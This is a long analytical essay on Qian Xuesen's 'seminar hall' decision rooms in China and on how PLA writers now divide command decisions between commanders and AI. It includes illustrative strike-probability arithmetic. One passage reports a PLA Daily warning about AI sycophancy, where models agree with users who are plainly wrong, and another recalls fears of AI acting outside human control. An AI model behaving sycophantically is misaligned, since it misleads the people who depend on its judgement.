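The researchers finished in July 2003, and the foundation then carried out its final review, which checks whether a team has delivered what it promised. This team had promised mainly methods and a prototype, and it delivered them. Its members assessed the results differently. Yu and Zhou wrote in 2005 that their work was "practically used in macroeconomic analyses". In the same year Gu Jifa and Tang Xijin, in a passage that Li and Zhu quote, wrote that "satisfying and convincing results have not yet been gained". Both statements could be true if economists were using some of the models and indicators but not the hall as a whole.

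Some of the project's insiders were harsher and called it "the emperor's new clothes". Li and Zhu say that technology came to set the standard for a good decision in the halls, as if a more impressive display made a result truer. They also say that the project's conclusions were reported to Jiang Zemin, that this report and the IIASA demonstration both drew "positive comments", and that the effect on the economy is unknown.

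The demonstration did help the researchers' careers. Tang's biography in an undated Beihang University conference programme mentions the special session at IIASA, along with a foreign tribute to the team's new thinking about people and organisations in complex systems. It also lists Tang's part in a preliminary research project for the PLA's General Armament Department, which shows that some of the same people worked for both civilian and military sponsors.

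### The hall at the Academy of Military Sciences

From about 2006 the Institute of Automation, where Dai worked, and the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) built a hall for strategic decisions. Wang and colleagues present its architecture alongside those of the macroeconomic hall and a system for simulating responses to major disasters. The AMS hall's functions included setting the agenda, comparing the two sides' forces, and evaluating plans for a strike. An invented session shows how these functions fit together.

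The organiser enters a question, such as whether to open a campaign by closing two enemy airfields with missiles, then chooses the experts and sends them the relevant files. The experts compare the two sides' forces. A simple count might show 200 combat aircraft for Red and 120 for Blue. If an air force planner points out that only 60 of Red's aircraft can reach the area and return, Red's advantage of five to three becomes a disadvantage of one to two. The software updates the comparison on everyone's screen and records the reason.

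Next, a missile planner proposes firing eight missiles at each airfield. Each missile has a 90 per cent chance of working, a 60 per cent chance of getting past the defences and a 50 per cent chance of hitting the runway badly enough to close it, so its overall chance of closing the runway is 27 per cent. The chance that all eight fail is 0.73⁸, or about 8 per cent, so the plan has a 92 per cent chance of closing any given airfield and about an 85 per cent chance of closing both.

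An air-defence specialist objects that Blue has just received new interceptors, and puts a missile's chance of getting past them at 30 per cent. Each missile's overall chance of success falls to 13.5 per cent, and the chance of closing both airfields falls to 47 per cent. To restore the original odds, Red would have to fire 18 missiles at each airfield instead of eight. The experts then rank this larger strike against the other options, and the moderator either closes the session or starts another round.

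Having the missile planner and the air-defence specialist look at the same number in one room is better than having two offices exchange memos. But the session cannot improve the 30 per cent figure if nobody present has good evidence about the interceptors. The panel could also refine the wrong estimate. Engineers can often repair a runway within hours, so how long it stays closed may matter more than the chance of closing it.

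Hu Jintao, who commanded the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, saw the hall in March 2008. He already admired Qian. In January he had visited Qian at home and recalled a lecture on systems engineering that Qian had given at the Central Party School decades earlier. The March visit is good evidence that metasynthesis had support at the top of the Party and the army. It is much weaker evidence that the hall worked, because the builders had prepared the demonstration, the academy was celebrating its fiftieth anniversary that month, and Hu already liked the idea.

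### What would have shown that a hall worked?

Demonstrations show that the equipment runs, and a leader's visit shows that the sponsor values the project, but neither shows whether people make better decisions with a hall than without one.

Large decisions are a poor place to make that comparison. Suppose a staff gets 60 per cent of its decisions right without a hall and 70 per cent with one, which would be an impressive gain. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed in each group as

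7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Comparing 350 strategic decisions made with a hall to 350 made without one would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 per cent level, but no country makes that many of each. Li and Zhu note that supporters also report metasynthesis projects on weapons analysis and on the Qinghai–Tibet railway, which opened in 2006. The railway runs well, but thousands of engineers built it and its success had many causes, so it is almost no evidence about any one method they used.

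The team could have tested a hall on smaller and more frequent questions. In economics, it could have forecast growth and inflation every quarter and compared its errors with those of ordinary forecasters. Officers could have worked through dozens of map exercises, half of them in the hall, with umpires who did not know which plans came from it. Such tests take a lot of work but are possible. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, had thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of world events, scored every forecast, and learned which ways of choosing people and pooling their estimates worked best.

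The AMS may have run tests like these in secret, and an army would not publish a good result from a map exercise against a named enemy. But secrecy does not explain the lack of such results from the macroeconomic hall, because its researchers were publishing freely and had good reason to report a forecast that beat competing ones.

### The reviews of 2019 and 2021

Xie Zongren, Feng Wei and Geng Kui, researchers from the AMS, later wrote one of the franker assessments, a review of the seminar hall and its prospects in the age of AI (2020, submitted September 2019). They wrote that research interest had cooled in recent years even as computer science advanced rapidly, and that this had made people wonder whether the "traditional" idea was out of date. After analysing problems in using the halls, they argued that big data, knowledge management and AI could give the idea a new start.

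They also explored the hall's prospects in strategic assessment, with AI to support it. The AMS hall had a similar purpose when Hu Jintao saw it eleven years earlier. If the academy had been using that hall routinely and successfully, its researchers would have had results to build on and would probably have treated the application as established rather than promising. This is only an inference, and they may not have been free to describe the academy's own system in a public journal.

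Wang and colleagues were more positive in 2021. They wrote that the halls had some successful applications, but that poor understanding of the idea and the inadequate technology of the time had limited their use. They believed that progress in big data, cloud computing and AI had brought the hall wide attention again. Their institute had built the AMS hall, and Wang Danli had worked on the consensus algorithm for the economic one, so they knew the subject well but also had an interest in the outcome. It is hard to see how both reviews can be right about the level of interest, since they appeared only a year or so apart. Perhaps the AMS researchers were describing the recent past and the Institute of Automation was describing the revival it hoped for.

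Tang Xijin conceded in 2009 that metasynthesis and the hall had drawn doubts and criticism all along, and responded with two further cases meant to broaden people's understanding of what a hall could be. That may be a fair clarification, but it also makes the idea harder to test, because the more things count as a hall, the easier it is to find one that succeeded.

### Technology, method or institutions?

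The explanation that the technology was immature is partly true. In the early 1990s few Chinese offices had networked computers, and the experts would have had to wait for each model run. But by the time Hu visited the AMS, an ordinary desktop computer could reach the speed Qian asked for, billions of operations a second. Xie and colleagues also describe interest falling while the technology improved. If slow computers had been the main obstacle, faster ones should have brought people back to the halls.

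A better argument for the hall is that it came about thirty years too early and would be worth building now to see whether it works. Computing power was probably never the main limit. The hard part was turning what people said into something a computer could use, and until recently a person had to do this by hand, by summarising arguments, choosing keywords and entering estimates. Programs became good at summarising long discussions only after both reviews appeared.

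The builders had already identified problems that faster machines would not solve. *Behavior criterion for expert group in hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering* (2001) argued that experts' conduct, alone and in groups, directly affects the decision and inevitably has shortcomings. It proposed a code of conduct for participants. Such a code can encourage experts to listen and give reasons, but it does little to reduce deference to rank.

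Li and Zhu blame the method. Besides complaining that Qian ignored conflicting interests, they object that the hall admits only elite experts, treats their differences as purely technical, and ignores whatever is not quantified. They also report an exchange that suggests Qian had a chance to correct this. In 1979 he wrote to Li Yaozi, a Chinese-born colleague in the United States, about his ideas on *wuli*, how things work, and *shili*, how to organise activities. Li Yaozi replied that he should add *renli*, human relations, because people's motives matter too, but Qian set the suggestion aside.

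Gu Jifa, who later worked on the macroeconomic hall, developed it into a method with Zhu and others. They had found that officials kept rejecting sound technical solutions because of unstated intentions. Another Chinese approach, experimental policy research, keeps Qian's repeated rounds, but the participants represent groups with something at stake, such as the two sides in a public hearing on prices. Each group has its own team of experts to collect evidence and check the other side's figures.

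Li and Zhu have a stake in these alternatives, since Zhu helped develop the first and Li the second. They also don't provide the comparison that the halls lack. They say the government has used experimental policy research in pricing hearings, but not whether it led to better prices. Still, their criticism fits the economic hall well, since any change in prices or wages makes some people worse off. It fits a strike plan less well, because the officers planning it all want it to succeed, though the air force and the missile force may both want the leading role and the budget that goes with it. A military hall could borrow the idea by giving each service its own analysts and letting them challenge each other's numbers.

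The institutions probably matter at least as much as the method. Academics built the economic hall, and ministries that had their own economists did not have to use it. The AMS advises the leadership but does not command forces, so a panel there could reach an excellent conclusion and then have to persuade a headquarters staff that had taken no part in the discussion. Qian's overall design department, by contrast, belonged to the missile academy and could settle a dispute between teams by changing the design.

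The way research projects are funded made this worse. Yu and Zhou wanted the hall to improve through use, as it accumulated records of earlier cases. That takes years of regular sessions, someone to keep the records and a client who keeps coming back. A four-year grant pays for a prototype and papers, and then the researchers have to find another grant. The builders could have met every project requirement and still left nobody responsible for running the hall.

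American rooms for computer-supported meetings had a similar history. Companies installed many of them, but the rooms tended to fall out of use when the trained facilitator moved to another job, even though the computers were good enough and the users were free to disagree with their government. This suggests that a room that depends on a skilled moderator and a committed client may be hard to sustain in any country, not only in China.

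On this evidence, immature technology explains the seminar hall's failures in the 1990s fairly well, but those after 2008 poorly. The available sources do not make clear how much of the remaining blame belongs to the method and how much to institutions, because no hall seems to have had both a client with real authority and several years of recorded use.

### What came after the halls

The idea spread into smaller and more ordinary tools. Liu, Tang and Gu presented their consultation hall in 2010 as a way to make everyday meetings more efficient and reduce their paperwork, a far more modest aim than managing an economy. Wang and colleagues describe a water-management platform based on the hall, which researchers at a space-industry institute published in 2019. In 2017 a group that included the aerospace industry's Second Academy, which descends from a branch of Qian's missile academy, published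 a study of crowd-intelligence design based on the hall. Metasynthesis suits product design better than strategy because the group can build the product and see whether it works.

Military researchers increasingly discuss the same problems in other terms. Wang Jikai, Dou Yajie and colleagues (2025), at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed "intelligent decision-making" in the engineering of military systems, from setting requirements to design, modelling and evaluation. Much of this was once the job of an overall design department. In their summary of the field, they sort its techniques into machine learning, optimisation, methods driven by data or knowledge, and supporting systems, and do not mention the seminar hall. They submitted the article in May 2023, so it describes the field as it stood two years before publication. A hall operating in a PLA headquarters in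 2025 or 2026 would probably be secret, so its absence from journals is weak evidence that none exists.

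## How do PLA writers now divide decisions between commanders and machines?

PLA authors use the term hybrid decision-making for command decisions that commanders, their staffs and AI systems produce together. Usually the machine calculates and proposes, and the commander decides. On 3 December 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, wrote that algorithms excel at fast calculation, recognising patterns and processing large amounts of information, while people understand complicated situations, see what a war is about, judge what matters and bear the final responsibility. Qian's principle of human-machine combination divided the work similarly.

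PLA writers give machines a large role in decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It describes research on software to combine information from land, sea, air and space, plan artillery fire and recommend where forces should deploy. Some of this work blurs the division between commander and machine. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University have tried to predict the intent of unmanned aircraft, such as whether an approaching drone is there to scout, attack or act as a decoy. Predicting intent would normally count as understanding the situation, which is supposed to be the commander's job.

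The PLA also has doubts about its commanders. Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025), a study of Chinese command systems for a Dutch think tank, traces a complaint that PLA leaders began making in 2015, known as the "five incapables". They said some officers could not judge a situation, understand what higher headquarters intended, make an operational decision, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The theory now reserves nearly the same tasks for people. Kania thinks a decade of more realistic training has brought real progress, though PLA reports still describe the problem as not fully resolved. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses more advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. If it does, commanders will rely on machines for the skills that are meant to justify giving commanders the final decision.

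### Why the commander has the last word

PLA Daily argued for human control on 31 December 2024, according to a South China Morning Post account that ran in Malaysia as The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). PLA Daily said that AI has no self-awareness and cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. It also said that AI works within the limits of its algorithms and often gives unoriginal responses, whereas a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weakness. Its final reason was that nobody can see fully how AI reaches its answers, so a human decision at the end guards against errors.

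Originality and reflection are reasons to leave decisions to commanders only as long as machines lack those abilities. Responsibility would remain a reason even if machines gained them, because a superior can dismiss a commander for a bad decision, but dismissing a program would serve no purpose.

The article also describes the commander's part in two ways that do not fit together easily. In one, "humans plan and AI executes". In the other, machines analyse the data and suggest actions, and the commander then chooses among them. Under the second arrangement, the commander no longer decides what the options are and may never think of one the machine left out.

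The headline "China's military warns" makes a PLA Daily article sound more official than it was. The newspaper's forum pages carry the views of individual officers and researchers, who disagree with one another, rather than orders. But Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, observes that whenever the newspaper has discussed AI and command over the years, it has repeated the reassurance that machines may sort data and draft options but authority stays with the human commander. This repetition suggests that the editors, at least, want officers to believe it.

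Official statements cover much less, and the ones described here don't specify how much a PLA brigade may leave to software. In Peru in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and China has submitted papers to the United Nations calling for human control of military AI. Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, has criticised the growing role of algorithms in combat decisions. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, Jiang was responding to reports that the Pentagon had asked American technology firms for unrestricted access to their AI, so his criticism was aimed at the United States.

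Kania considers the PLA's debate fairly pragmatic. PLA writers have been less inclined than their American and NATO counterparts to treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement, and more interested in which mix of people and machines would win.

### From incoming reports to an issued order

In June 2026 Chen Xichun and Zhu Huifang proposed in PLA Daily that headquarters borrow the "workflow" from office software, meaning a fixed sequence of standard tasks, each with someone responsible for it and a trigger that starts the next. Their proposal mainly covers how reports come in and orders go out, while the New Year's Eve article covers the decision in between. A hypothetical case shows how the two fit together.

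A Red brigade is defending a river with one reserve battalion. A drone, a foot patrol and a radio-listening post all report Blue activity near the northern bridge.

| Stage | What the machine proposes | What the commander settles |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive | One map, built from reports in a standard format and sorted by priority | Which question matters most, here where the main attack will come |
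| Assessment | A 79 per cent chance that the main attack is in the north | Whether to believe that figure |
| Options | Simulated results for each possible use of the reserve | The aim, the acceptable losses and the choice |
| Order | Draft plans and timings for every battalion | Approval, and what each battalion may do without asking |
| Execution | Warnings of delays and shortages, with suggested changes | Whether to change the decision |

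Chen and Zhu want headquarters to give every report a standard code for its type, format, priority and who may see it. The codes would help the software recognise that a drone's "vehicle column" and a patrol's "about thirty trucks" are probably the same vehicles.

The 79 per cent comes from combining the reports. Suppose that before they arrived, Red thought a main attack in the north and a feint were equally likely. The patrol has seen trucks carrying bridging equipment, which accompany 80 per cent of main attacks but only 30 per cent of feints. The listening post has heard heavy radio traffic, which accompanies 70 per cent of main attacks and 50 per cent of feints. The odds of a main attack are then (0.8/0.3) × (0.7/0.5), or about 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent.

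The software then simulates the options. If the reserve moves north, Red loses 1 kilometre of ground if the attack comes there and 10 if it comes in the south. If the reserve stays in the centre, Red loses 4 kilometres either way. With a 79 per cent chance of an attack in the north, Red loses an average of 2.9 kilometres by moving the reserve north, so the software recommends that option.

But Blue may know that Red looks for bridging trucks, and may send them on 70 per cent of its feints. If so, the chance of a main attack in the north falls to 62 per cent, the average loss from moving north rises to about 4.5 kilometres, and keeping the reserve in the centre becomes the better choice. The recommendation therefore depends on how often Blue uses the trucks to deceive Red, which past data may not show.

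On 5 November 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily made much the same complaint in general terms. AI has made the battlefield more transparent, the contributor wrote, but it has embedded uncertainty in a better hidden form in every link of the command process rather than removing it. In June another contributor to the paper had warned officers against pursuing "precise command" mechanically or as an absolute. In the river case, a figure of 79 per cent on a screen looks more certain than an officer saying "probably the north", although both rest on the same guess about Blue.

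The commander can also do something the software has not listed. He might keep the real reserve in the centre and send a few noisy vehicles north with their radios on, so that Blue believes the reserve has moved. PLA writers usually mean this sort of trick when they credit people with creativity. The commander may also refuse the software's proposal to blow up the bridge, even though it scores well in the simulation, because the corps needs the bridge for its own counterattack next week.

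Once the commander has chosen, Chen and Zhu want the decision broken down into plans for every level, unit and post, with clear responsibilities and timings. They also want each level of command to have some authority to act on its own. The northern battalion, for example, might be allowed to fall back 2 kilometres without asking. How much authority to grant is one of the commander's most important decisions, and software can hardly make it.

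### Three ways of sharing a decision

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review from October 2025, sorts the ways of dividing decisions between humans and machines into three types. It covers medicine, driving and factories as well as armies, so it is better evidence of how Chinese engineers think than of PLA doctrine.

In human-dominated decisions, a person stays in charge and the machine advises, which suits uncertain, open-ended problems. For example, when an electricity company decides which equipment to repair first, a program can rank the equipment by urgency and engineers can correct the ranking. Their corrections also train the program.

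Machine-dominated decisions suit problems with less uncertainty. The software includes a model of how people behave and does most of the decision-making itself. For example, it can set the timing of traffic lights after estimating how often drivers will take a risk as the signal changes.

In collaborative decisions, people and machines work as equals with complementary strengths. One medical program learns when to involve a doctor in a diagnosis and when to continue without one, so that the doctor's time goes to the cases where it helps most.

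In the river case, deciding how to use the reserve would be human-dominated, and the timetable for moving it could be machine-dominated. Judging where Blue will attack is probably the best candidate for collaboration, because the software can weigh more reports than any officer, while the officer may know more about Blue's habits.

The review's military examples offer little evidence of Chinese practice, because all eight entries in its table of military systems serve the US armed forces. They include Palantir's Gotham, a data-analysis platform, and Aegis, which US Navy ships use to detect, track and destroy incoming aircraft and missiles.

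Sorting decisions mainly by uncertainty also leaves out time, and the most difficult decisions are both urgent and uncertain. In July 1988 the crew of the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* had a few minutes to identify an aircraft approaching over the Persian Gulf. They decided it was an Iranian fighter descending to attack and shot it down. It was an airliner with 290 people on board, and the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The decision was human-dominated, as the review would recommend for an uncertain case, and the crew misread the system's data under pressure.

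### Fast tactical decisions

PLA writers have argued about how much decision-making to hand over to machines since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. According to Kania, Liu Guozhi, who then ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, expected a mixture of human and machine intelligence to become the highest form of intelligence.

The case for machines rests mostly on speed. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) compared how long armies took to observe, decide and act in successive wars. The time fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The contributor concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow-witted.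 But the last of these figures, and probably the others, measure the time needed to find and hit a target, not to plan a campaign, which still took months in 2003.

Some officers want machines to do much more than advise. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues quote Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, the headquarters responsible for Taiwan. In 2025 Gao and Chen described a model in which nobody decides beforehand which weapon will hit which target. Headquarters issues a live list of targets, and the software assesses what each weapon could do, assigns the strikes itself and coordinates them until they are finished. They call this *paidan*, the word Chinese ride-hailing firms use for sending jobs to drivers.

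Suppose Red has a rocket battery and one aircraft, and the target list contains a radar and a bridge. The battery has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the radar, or a 70 per cent chance of destroying the bridge. The aircraft's chances are 60 and 20 per cent. If the targets count equally, sending the battery to the radar and the aircraft to the bridge scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The reverse scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the software picks the reverse. If the radar counts three times as much as the bridge, the first pairing scores 2.6 and the second 2.5, so the software picks the first. The two pairings score the same when the radar counts 2.5 times as much as the bridge.

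No officer chooses a weapon in this example, but someone has to decide how much the radar is worth. Commanders could therefore keep a good deal of control over such a system by setting the values themselves and revising them as the battle changes. But Gao and Chen do not mention a commander in the description RAND quotes.

Other PLA authors expect machines' share of decisions to grow in phases. In the first, a commander could ask a language model trained on past wars for similar cases. Kania cites PLA researchers who propose command systems made up of several AI agents. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology think groups of unmanned systems will increasingly become the "main actors" in war as their autonomy improves.

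Writers who want to reserve judgement for people reply that speed is no use if the decision is wrong. The New Year's Eve article says that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for the final decision, but this is a weak example because navies already let some guns fire at missiles automatically. The writers' stronger argument is that an enemy can exploit a fast system. Two of them, Zeng and Li, warned in 2024 that fake signals, maps and videos could create a new kind of fog of war for AI. If software assigns strikes within seconds, a decoy radar that fools it can draw the rocket battery's fire before an officer has looked at the picture.

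The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because one is thinking mostly of single strikes and the other of whole operations. But a strike on the wrong ship can turn a blockade into a war, so the two levels can't always be separated.

The worries have changed since 2020. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) feared that human supervision might weaken drastically or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, and that AI would increase the temptation to strike first by leaving the other side less time to react. The articles of 2026 tend to assume that a person will be involved, and focus on how well that person will judge with a machine's help. In June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. The writer called it far more dangerous in military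 use than in daily life because it erodes the quality of command decisions.

This reading rests on a few of the newspaper's many articles. Still, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found that PLA publications from 2024 and 2025 paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. The 2020 warning seems to have disappeared from PLA writing in those years without anyone answering it.

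### Delegation and Party control

Faster machines also give people more decisions to approve. If software proposes 200 strikes an hour and a commander needs three minutes to check each one, the commander can check only 20. Checking all 200 would leave 18 seconds for each. The commander can skip most of the targets, approve strikes without checking them properly, or split the work among ten officers.

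Sharing decision-making authority is close to what Western armies call mission command, in which a senior officer states the aim and leaves juniors to decide how to achieve it. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic tension in PLA writing on the subject. PLA authors recognise that new technology and large volumes of battlefield data will demand more and more of human decision-makers, and some of them recommend mission command. But the Party strongly prefers political control through centralised command. Each PLA unit also has a political commissar who shares authority with its commander, and senior officers tend to micromanage.

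The RAND researchers describe three possible outcomes. Beijing might trust its officers and delegate fully, which would make the PLA faster and harder to disable by attacking its headquarters. It might keep command centralised and accept slower and poorer decisions. Or senior leaders might accept delegation while middle-ranking commanders distrust their subordinates. In that case, senior commanders might bypass whole levels of command, some units would perform well, and others would exceed their authority in a crisis. The researchers expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete, which is closest to the third outcome.

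Recent PLA articles call for both flexibility and central control. In October 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily called for "flexible command", with "dynamic authorisation" as one of its mechanisms, on condition that the army keeps to centralised, unified command. Dynamic authorisation presumably means that headquarters widens or narrows a unit's freedom as the situation changes. That could work while communications hold, but once an enemy jams them, the unit is left with whatever authority it had at that moment.

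AI could also strengthen central control, because a top commander who can see every unit's data may be tempted to direct battalions personally. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research group, suggests that if corruption persists in the high command, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyal officers. Lim argues that Xi is already testing the promise that AI will not replace commanders. The Runway, an Australian air force site, summarises an argument that Xi's purges have removed many experienced leaders and left China relying more on AI, while political pressure distorts the data that the AI depends on. If a frightened officer exaggerates a unit's readiness, both the general and the software will be working from false information.

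So far this is mostly an inference from the purges and from what would suit the leadership. NBR itself lists political risk among the obstacles to AI in command, along with bias, unreliable systems and shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people. Party leaders who distrust their generals may also distrust a program that nobody can fully explain.

### What PLA units have shown

There is less evidence of how the PLA divides decisions in practice than there is theory, and the evidence is scarcest for decisions close to command. Army, navy and air force units all report using AI to manage warehouses. In January 2026 a state television programme reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested a system that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. One person can hardly make separate decisions for each drone, so the software must make some of them,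 but the test does not show which decisions the PLA would leave to software in war.

On 19 July 2026 PLA Daily published a feature about a unit whose software workshop was upgrading the algorithms of its "digital staff officer". The reporter and an engineer there discussed calculations about armoured columns, a staff job of the kind that PLA theory gives to machines. The feature reports practice, but PLA Daily has an incentive to print successes.

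Kania describes decision-support systems that the PLA has tried in wargames, reportedly including the "War Skull" series from the same university. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, a research institute of CETC, the state electronics group, displayed a joint command system that it said could give commanders intelligent assistance. Defense One (2025) lists a digital command-and-control system, offering real-time battlefield awareness, among the products at a Chinese display. Firms display products they hope to sell, so these exhibits are not evidence that any headquarters relies on the systems. Kania thinks development almost certainly goes further than these displays reveal.

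Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, with no concrete applications or results. None of this evidence includes how often commanders in exercises overruled the software, or how often they were right to, which are the figures that would best show who really decides.

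## How much of current PLA thinking comes from Qian?

Current PLA writing assigns calculation to machines and judgement to people, much as Qian did. So does a good deal of American and European writing by people who have probably never heard of him. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the PLA got the idea from Qian. Showing his influence requires evidence that would be unlikely to exist without it.

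Four kinds of evidence would point to Qian's influence on current PLA thinking. People trained by Qian or his circle might now be writing the PLA's theory, institutions might be using his methods as well as his name, and authors might cite him when they explain their own ideas. PLA writing might also contain ideas found in Qian's work and in few other places, such as a panel of experts who dispute a model's results over repeated rounds. The principle that people lead and machines assist is not this last kind of evidence, because almost everyone who writes about human-machine decision-making holds it.

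### People trained in the tradition

The best-documented link is Hu Xiaofeng, who studied in a department associated with Qian, worked on the seminar hall and later ran the PLA's main wargaming effort. Si Guangya, his co-author on the 1999 hall design, co-wrote a 2023 paper on using machine learning to work out what capabilities a new way of fighting would need. Wang, Dou and colleagues cite that paper in their 2025 review from the National University of Defense Technology.

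Hu, the officer with the clearest link back to Qian, also learned from the Americans about AI in command. In July 2016 he gave a lecture on the challenge of making command systems intelligent, which analysed an American programme called Deep Green at length (Kania 2017, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started Deep Green in the 2000s. A commander would sketch a plan, a computer would simulate how the battle might develop from there, and the system would warn the commander when events were heading towards a situation that no plan covered.

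Sun Bolin, a retired major general born in 1936, is another good test of Qian's influence. He once headed the operations research institute at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) and served on the boards of journals in the field. In *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military*, Sun (2026) quotes Sunzi, Engels, Mao and Xi Jinping, but never Qian. Thirteen of his 41 references are PLA Daily articles from 2025, one of them co-written by Hu. The only Qian in the list is an unrelated PLA Daily contributor.

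Sun also disagrees with Qian about the value of expert experience. Sun lists reliance on it among the weaknesses of traditional wargames, along with hand-written rules and limited data, and says such games are inefficient and subjective. Qian and Wang Shouyun thought a combat model was unusable without expert experience.

A survey of military AI in an automation journal doesn't have to cover the history of ideas, and Sun may not have thought of Qian while writing it, but few living authors had more reason to mention him.

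### The institute that bears his name

In April 2018 the AMS and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the country's main space contractor, opened the Qian Xuesen Military Systems Engineering Research Institute. Both founders were well placed to continue Qian's work. The AMS had helped build the strategic seminar hall that Hu Jintao saw in 2008. CASC took part through its China Academy of Aerospace Systems Science and Engineering, which appears to have absorbed the 710 Institute, where Yu Jingyuan had studied grain prices and wages.

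But CASC often names things after Qian. According to China Space News' *CASC Commemorates 100th Birth Anniversary of Qian Xuesen* (2011), the company gave this academy its present name at a centenary ceremony, where it also unveiled two Qian Xuesen laboratories and launched a series of books about him. In November 2018, seven months after the military institute opened, the academy helped organise a Beijing exhibition on Qian as an outstanding model of the patriotic intellectual (Science & Technology Review, 2018). An organisation that honours its founder this often might well have named the institute after him whatever methods it planned to use.

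Government policy at the time offers another explanation. In early 2017 the leadership set up a commission under Xi to promote the integration of military and civilian development. Kania's 2017 article also mentions an earlier research institute for intelligent equipment, which opened in late 2016 with the PLA's support and had the same aim. Officials were asking for joint institutes of this kind, so one shared by a PLA academy and a state contractor could have been set up without Qian's influence.

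Public sources don't establish whether the institute carries on metasynthesis, because they don't show whether it convenes panels, gives them models to challenge, and has a client that acts on the answers. Seventeen months after it opened, Xie and colleagues at the AMS submitted their article saying that interest in the seminar hall had cooled. That is only mild evidence that the institute isn't continuing the work, since new institutes are slow to produce results. The opening does show that the academy's leaders wanted to be associated with Qian in 2018.

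### What recent papers cite

The review of decision-making in military systems engineering by Wang, Dou and colleagues has 185 references, and none is by Qian or his co-authors Yu and Dai. That is surprising for a review on this subject from a PLA university that has taught systems engineering for decades.

Their basic concepts have other sources. They call their field system-of-systems engineering and cite two American authorities on it, Mark Maier and Charles Keating. In 1998 Maier defined a system of systems as one whose parts could do useful work by themselves and have separate managers. A naval task force fits this definition, but a missile does not, since its engine is useless without the rest of it. Qian's overall design department could order any team to change its part, but nobody has quite that authority over a system of systems, whose parts mostly exist before anyone decides to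 combine them.

The tools the review covers are also largely foreign. Two of the seven studies it lists under modelling use DoDAF, the US Defense Department's standard framework for describing a military system in diagrams. The methods it compares for ranking options include ELECTRE from France, PROMETHEE from Belgium, VIKOR from the former Yugoslavia and TODIM from Brazil.

One method in the review does use a group of experts. It was published in 2021 by a team that included Dou, and it chooses between weapons when each expert has only part of the information, using a network of how much the experts trust one another. The builders of the seminar halls worked on much the same problem, but Wang, Dou and colleagues classify the method as optimisation and place it among general techniques for group decisions, with no reference to metasynthesis.

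*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, the civilian-and-military review from October 2025, does cite Qian. Its early references trace the history of the subject, beginning with the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", followed by a paper of the same year on cyborgs, an essay on computing as a public utility, and Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI. Next is a 1993 speech by Qian on man-machine-environment systems engineering, a Chinese field related to ergonomics that covers problems such as fitting a cockpit to its pilot. He is the only twentieth-century Chinese author in that sequence, and most of the others are American.

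*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller sign of what counts as standard knowledge. It prints some answers from a language model the team built for command and control. Asked how a military decision is reached, the model lists steps that begin with analysing the opponent, judging the situation and drawing up plans. The commander does the analysis, and the answer mentions no panel. A language model tends to repeat what is most common in its training material, so the answer probably reflects ordinary command textbooks.

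The more often Chinese authors cite Qian out of courtesy, the weaker a citation is as evidence that their ideas descend from his, and the stronger a missing citation is as evidence that they don't. Suppose that authors whose ideas descend from Qian's cite him 60 per cent of the time and other authors 5 per cent. A citation then multiplies the odds of descent by 12 (0.6/0.05), and a missing one multiplies them by 0.42 (0.4/0.95). If courtesy citations raise the two figures to 80 and 40 per cent, a citation only doubles the odds, and a missing one cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6).

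Many writers praise Qian. Six years after his death, a writer in Science and Technology Daily (2015) compared the mass of writing in his praise to the sea and the tide. Ma, whose essay explains parts of Qian's method well, calls him a talent that China produces once in several centuries and says that no master elsewhere has surpassed him. Even Jiang, a careful historian of the missile programme, recommends Qian's management ideas as a valuable reference for the current policy of scientific self-reliance. But this writing is mostly commemoration or history, and the technical authors seem to feel free to leave him out.

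### A panel or a commander

Qian's version can be compared with the current PLA picture of command point by point.

| | Qian's metasynthesis | Current PLA picture |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Experts from many fields, in discussion | A commander, with a small staff |
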